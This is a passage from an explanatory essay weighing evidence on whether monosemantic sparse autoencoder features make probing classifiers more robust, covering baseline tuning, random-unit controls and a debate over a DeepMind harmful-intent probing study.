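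Nobody has tested whether the difference between images and text explains the disagreement. Researchers could start by swapping the baselines, using a tuned penalty on ImageNet-100 and an untuned one on the text datasets. If the SAE's advantage disappeared on ImageNet-100 and one appeared on the text datasets, tuning would explain most of the disagreement. They could also use a control from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains probes on 20 randomly chosen active SAE units. If random units did as well as the most relevant ones, the probe wouldn't need a unit dedicated to the concept.

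### How much do these failures count?

SAE features are imperfectly monosemantic, and most SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* missed nearly all the true features in artificial data. SAE failures are therefore only partial evidence against the idea that monosemanticity makes networks robust. Better features might do better, as they did in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data.

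But if SAE features aren't monosemantic enough for their failures to count as evidence, the SAE gains that Zhang and colleagues report can't count for much either. SAE features also don't have to be perfectly monosemantic for the test to be useful. If they are more monosemantic than raw activations, and monosemanticity improves robustness, they should have at least a small advantage.

Even perfect features might not help a probe that can use only a few of them. A task such as recognizing harmful intent may depend on many concepts, and an ordinary probe can combine as many as it needs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related objection to the DeepMind study, arguing that it mainly tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large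 gap still suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. If Marks is right, the study is weaker evidence against SAEs but stronger evidence against the claim that monosemantic features make classifiers robust.
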